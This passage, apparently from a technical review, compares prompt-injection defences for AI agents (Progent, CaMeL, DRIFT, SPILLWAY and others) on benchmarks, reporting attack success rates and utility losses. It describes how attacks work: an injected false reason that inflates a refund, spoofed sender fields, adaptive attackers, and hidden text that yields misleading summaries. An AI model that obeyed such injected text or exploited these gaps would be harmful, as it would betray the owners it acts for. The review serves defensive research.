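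Most of the researchers behind AutoDojo also worked on ROPE, so ROPE's good result there needs outside confirmation. Lim and colleagues provide some, finding that a fixed attack succeeded against ROPE 0.5 per cent of the time on average. They also replayed texts from PISmith, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Of these, 0.7 per cent succeeded against ROPE, compared with 56.8 per cent against an undefended agent, but the texts had not been adapted to ROPE.

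More knowledge of a defence doesn't always help an automated attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker PIGuard's internal scores and told it why each attempt failed, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 per cent. It concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts less persuasive to the agent, much like the attack on Progent's rule-writing model. Human attackers may handle this trade-off better, which is one reason to treat automated tests as a minimum.

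### What harder tasks do to a defence

AgentDyn provided stronger evidence that defences make agents less useful than that the defences are insecure. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average and give the agent about 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble choosing permissions with so many tools. Its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly every tool the agent needed, and a GPT-4o agent completed 6.7 per cent of the tasks, down from 53.3 per cent.

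Many AgentDyn tasks depend on helpful instructions from websites or emails, which the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI couldn't distinguish from attacks. The same agent completed 10 per cent of the tasks with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI. PromptGuard 2 had little effect on utility when there was no attack, but when there was one, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed, and utility fell from 60 to 21 per cent.

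These losses may be larger than an owner would see in practice. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but a real product could ask the user about a blocked call and then continue. They also used a fixed attack, and they chose somewhat older models because newer ones had probably seen that attack in training.

Meta SecAlign performed best, completing 55 per cent of tasks with a 9.0 per cent attack success rate. Li and colleagues suggest that training the model may be the more practical approach. But Nasr and colleagues achieved a 96 per cent attack success rate against the same model, so this advice doesn't apply where attackers adapt.

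Simple warnings in the prompt can also do well against fixed attacks. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work entirely through the command line. In cases chosen because attacks often succeeded, adding warnings reduced the attack success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent, whereas separate safety classifiers left it at about 44 per cent. The warnings reduced some models' utility more than others'.

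### Attacks that alter the owner's own task

Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that uses only permitted actions. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon studied something close to this in November 2026. In one of their cases, a marketplace asks its agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and tells it that the order record determines the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false reason to pay $1,074.99. If the attack works, the agent still uses the right tool to settle the dispute, but it pays too much.

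The buyer's evidence doesn't have to contain anything that looks like an instruction, so Zhang and colleagues define an injection as outside text meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. They wrote 90 cases involving office work, software projects and a marketplace. Most cases have several versions, in which the attacker seeks the same harmful result in different ways, such as by demanding it, inventing a rule or misstating the facts.

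The table puts their results, averaged over five models, beside those for a GPT-4o agent on AgentDyn.

| Defence | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks succeeding | Altered tasks, tasks completed | Altered tasks, attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 95.3% | 17.0% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 98.7% | 15.6% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% | 98.5% | 10.4% |
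| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 74.9% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 88.9% | 7.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 1.3% |

Progent did well in the June test but gave almost no protection here. In a closer look at two of the models, it blocked only eight of 116 harmful calls. The refund tool has to be available, and the correct amount isn't in the owner's request, so a rule written from that request can't easily exclude a wrong amount.

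DRIFT did better, mostly because it removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. With only that filter switched on, 2.4 per cent of attacks that demanded a result succeeded, compared with 12.1 per cent of those that misstated the facts. A developer who tested only attacks that demanded a result would greatly overestimate DRIFT's protection.

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack because its policies required details such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. But the agent completed only 13.3 per cent of its tasks, even though Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies and labelled the fields themselves. Sandwiching, which repeats the owner's request, reduced the attack success rate by more than a third without reducing utility. The request in this benchmark always states which source the agent should base its decision on, so repeating it may remind the agent not to rely on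 the buyer.

Real owners rarely say which record should settle a question, which could make their agents easier to mislead. But each attack targeted a decision the agent was certain to face, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. The main attacks weren't adapted to each defence, so even CaMeL's 1.3 per cent doesn't show how it would do against someone who had studied its policies.

### SPILLWAY

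SPILLWAY, published in November 2026, tries to check where data and money go without making the agent much slower or less useful. It relies on tools returning some information in separate fields. A mail tool, for example, returns the sender's address in one field and the body in another. SPILLWAY's software builds a list of addresses and account numbers from fields meant for them, and never adds anything from free text such as an email's body.

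When the agent proposes to send something or make a payment, ordinary code checks the target address or account. It allows any target the owner named. It also allows a target on the list, unless the same target appears in free text that a stranger could have written. A few fixed rules cover targets the owner described indirectly. The agent can therefore reply to an email's sender, but SPILLWAY at first refuses an address found only in meeting notes.

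Two other parts make the system less rigid. One deletes text that matches known injection patterns before the agent reads it, and keeps a copy of what it deleted. The other is a language model that can reconsider some refused calls, such as the one to the address in the notes, but never a call whose target appeared in the deleted text.

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three fairly small models in all four AgentDojo environments. None of 2,847 attempts with the standard attack sent anything to an attacker's target. When there was no attack, the agents completed 52.2 per cent of their tasks with SPILLWAY and 54.0 per cent without it. Under attack, they completed 47.4 per cent with SPILLWAY and 41.7 per cent without it, because SPILLWAY deleted the instructions that would have distracted them. In the overhead test, SPILLWAY added less than one model call per task, while MELON, Progent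 and DRIFT added between 2.2 and 13.6.

SPILLWAY's deletion rules recognise AgentDojo's standard attack, so a perfect score against it is weaker evidence than it seems. A separate test with one of the models gives better evidence for the design, because the check on targets also kept the attack success rate at zero without any deletion. No attack succeeded against SPILLWAY in the 389 test cases that used AutoDojo's attacks on Progent, although its designers had used four of those cases to develop their rules. In a new set of attacks written to beat DRIFT, 1.4 per cent succeeded against SPILLWAY. PISmith's texts succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time, but the agent completed only 26.3 per cent of its tasks while facing them. All of these attacks came from elsewhere, and nobody in the study adapted one to SPILLWAY.

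SPILLWAY's main proof assumes that attackers can write only free text. This assumption fails for every mailbox a personal agent reads, because a stranger who sends an email also supplies the sender's address, which goes onto the list. Lim and colleagues tried 126 cases of this kind, and only one attack worked on the undefended agent. SPILLWAY blocked that attack, but one blocked attack is very little evidence of how well it defends a mailbox.

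### What a formal guarantee covers

A formal guarantee for an agent means that, if certain assumptions hold, the software will never run a tool call that breaks a stated policy, whatever an attacker writes. No benchmark can establish that, but the guarantee is only as good as the policy and the assumptions.

Progent's guarantee shows how little a policy may promise. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Unless someone approves an expansion, every revised policy P′ satisfies

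A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A hostile email therefore can't give the agent new powers without approval. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the calls already in A(P) are safe, and they could include an inflated refund. In the designers' main test, the software approved every expansion, so the guarantee placed no limit on what the agent could do. The 1.0 per cent was measured and did not follow from the proof.

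Guarantees based on provenance hold only if the labels are right. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A model can also misread text that the software has recorded correctly. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) made models mistake an attacker's text for trusted details such as a sender's name. These attacks had success rates of up to 50 per cent against defences that had limited ordinary injected instructions to rates of 0.0 to 0.7 per cent. A check can resist this only if it uses the software's own record of the sender. According to Lim and colleagues, CaMeL with a strict policy was the exception among the defences tested.

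The tools must also be trustworthy, because their descriptions could otherwise mislead the planner, as *SPA* warns. SPILLWAY also excludes tools that put an attacker's address in a trusted field.

A security proof also depends on the software around the agent working as the proof assumes. The researchers who took over Meta's Muse used a browser bug, which a proof about tool calls would not cover. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that connecting agents can break a guarantee even when CaMeL protects each one. A sound system may still leak information in ways its policy does not cover. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, including one where an attacker could learn something private from whether an error stopped the program.

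### False summaries

Hidden text can do harm through a false summary alone, as with the phishing emails that Barracuda reported. If the owner believes the summary and pays a fake invoice through their bank's website, there is no harmful tool call for CaMeL, Progent or SPILLWAY to block. The CaMeL and Progent papers explicitly leave this kind of harm out of scope.

Shi and colleagues say they left out the two hotel attacks because someone who controls the information about a hotel can simply change it, which would fool a human reader too. This argument is fair for a false review but weaker for hidden text, which a person reading the email would never see. A summary can also remove clues that would make a reader suspicious, such as who made the claim.

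Zhang and colleagues' definition helps separate these cases. If a seller lies about the condition of its own goods, the agent has received misinformation from the right source and needs independent evidence to discover the lie. If the seller misstates the marketplace's refund policy, it is speaking about something it has no authority over, and the agent could check the policy itself. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in free text, such as an email body or a note explaining a decision, so checking recipients and amounts would not have caught it.

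SPILLWAY removes some injected recommendations from the agent's final answer, but its proofs don't cover that step. As another partial remedy, the software could attach the source to each claim in a summary, so that the owner could open the original. The model shouldn't do this itself, since the EchoLeak email could stop Copilot from naming its source. Taint labels could also mark any summary that drew on a stranger's text, but most summaries of an ordinary mailbox would then carry the mark, and owners would probably learn to ignore it.
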